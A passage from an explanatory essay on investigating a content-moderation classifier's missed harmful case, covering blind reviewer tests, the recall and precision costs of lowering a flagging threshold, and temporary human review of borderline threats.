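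| A flag that staff confirmed but didn't escalate | The criteria for acting, or whoever applied them | New criteria or a different decision-maker |

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account belongs in the last row, where no change to the software's threshold would have helped.

To guard against hindsight bias, the investigators can mix the missed case with 50 others that had similar scores and give them all to reviewers who don't know which one led to harm. If most reviewers pick it out, someone should have caught it. If they rate it about the same as the rest, the operator's rules can't separate such cases, and it would be unfair to blame whoever handled this one. Reviewers who have followed the news may recognise the case, so the operator may need to use outside reviewers or change details of the case.

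Running the software on new cases of the same kind shows whether the miss fits the published error rate. If the operator then wants to lower the threshold, it can first use its audit to estimate the effects. Suppose the new threshold would flag the 50,000 highest-scoring posts that the software now clears, and the audit suggests that 5,000 of them are harmful. Recall would rise from 90% to 95%, but false alarms would rise from 10,000 to 55,000 and precision would fall from 90% to 63%. The change adds nine false alarms for every extra harmful post it catches, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of threats but not of rude jokes, in which case the operator should change the threshold only for threats.

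If an operator fears more attacks of the same kind and can't wait for an audit, it can send borderline threats to human reviewers for a few weeks without removing them automatically. It should set an end date at the start, because managers will be reluctant to lift the precaution later in case another attack follows.

Hospitals have investigated individual failures in this way for decades, with mixed results. Peerally and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that such investigations too often look for a single cause and end in weak remedies. Unlike a hospital, the operator of a review queue can rerun thousands of old cases through the repaired software and count what changes. It can also schedule another audit of cleared posts and announce the date. If that audit finds as many misses of this kind as before, the repair has failed, even if no further case has reached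 the news.
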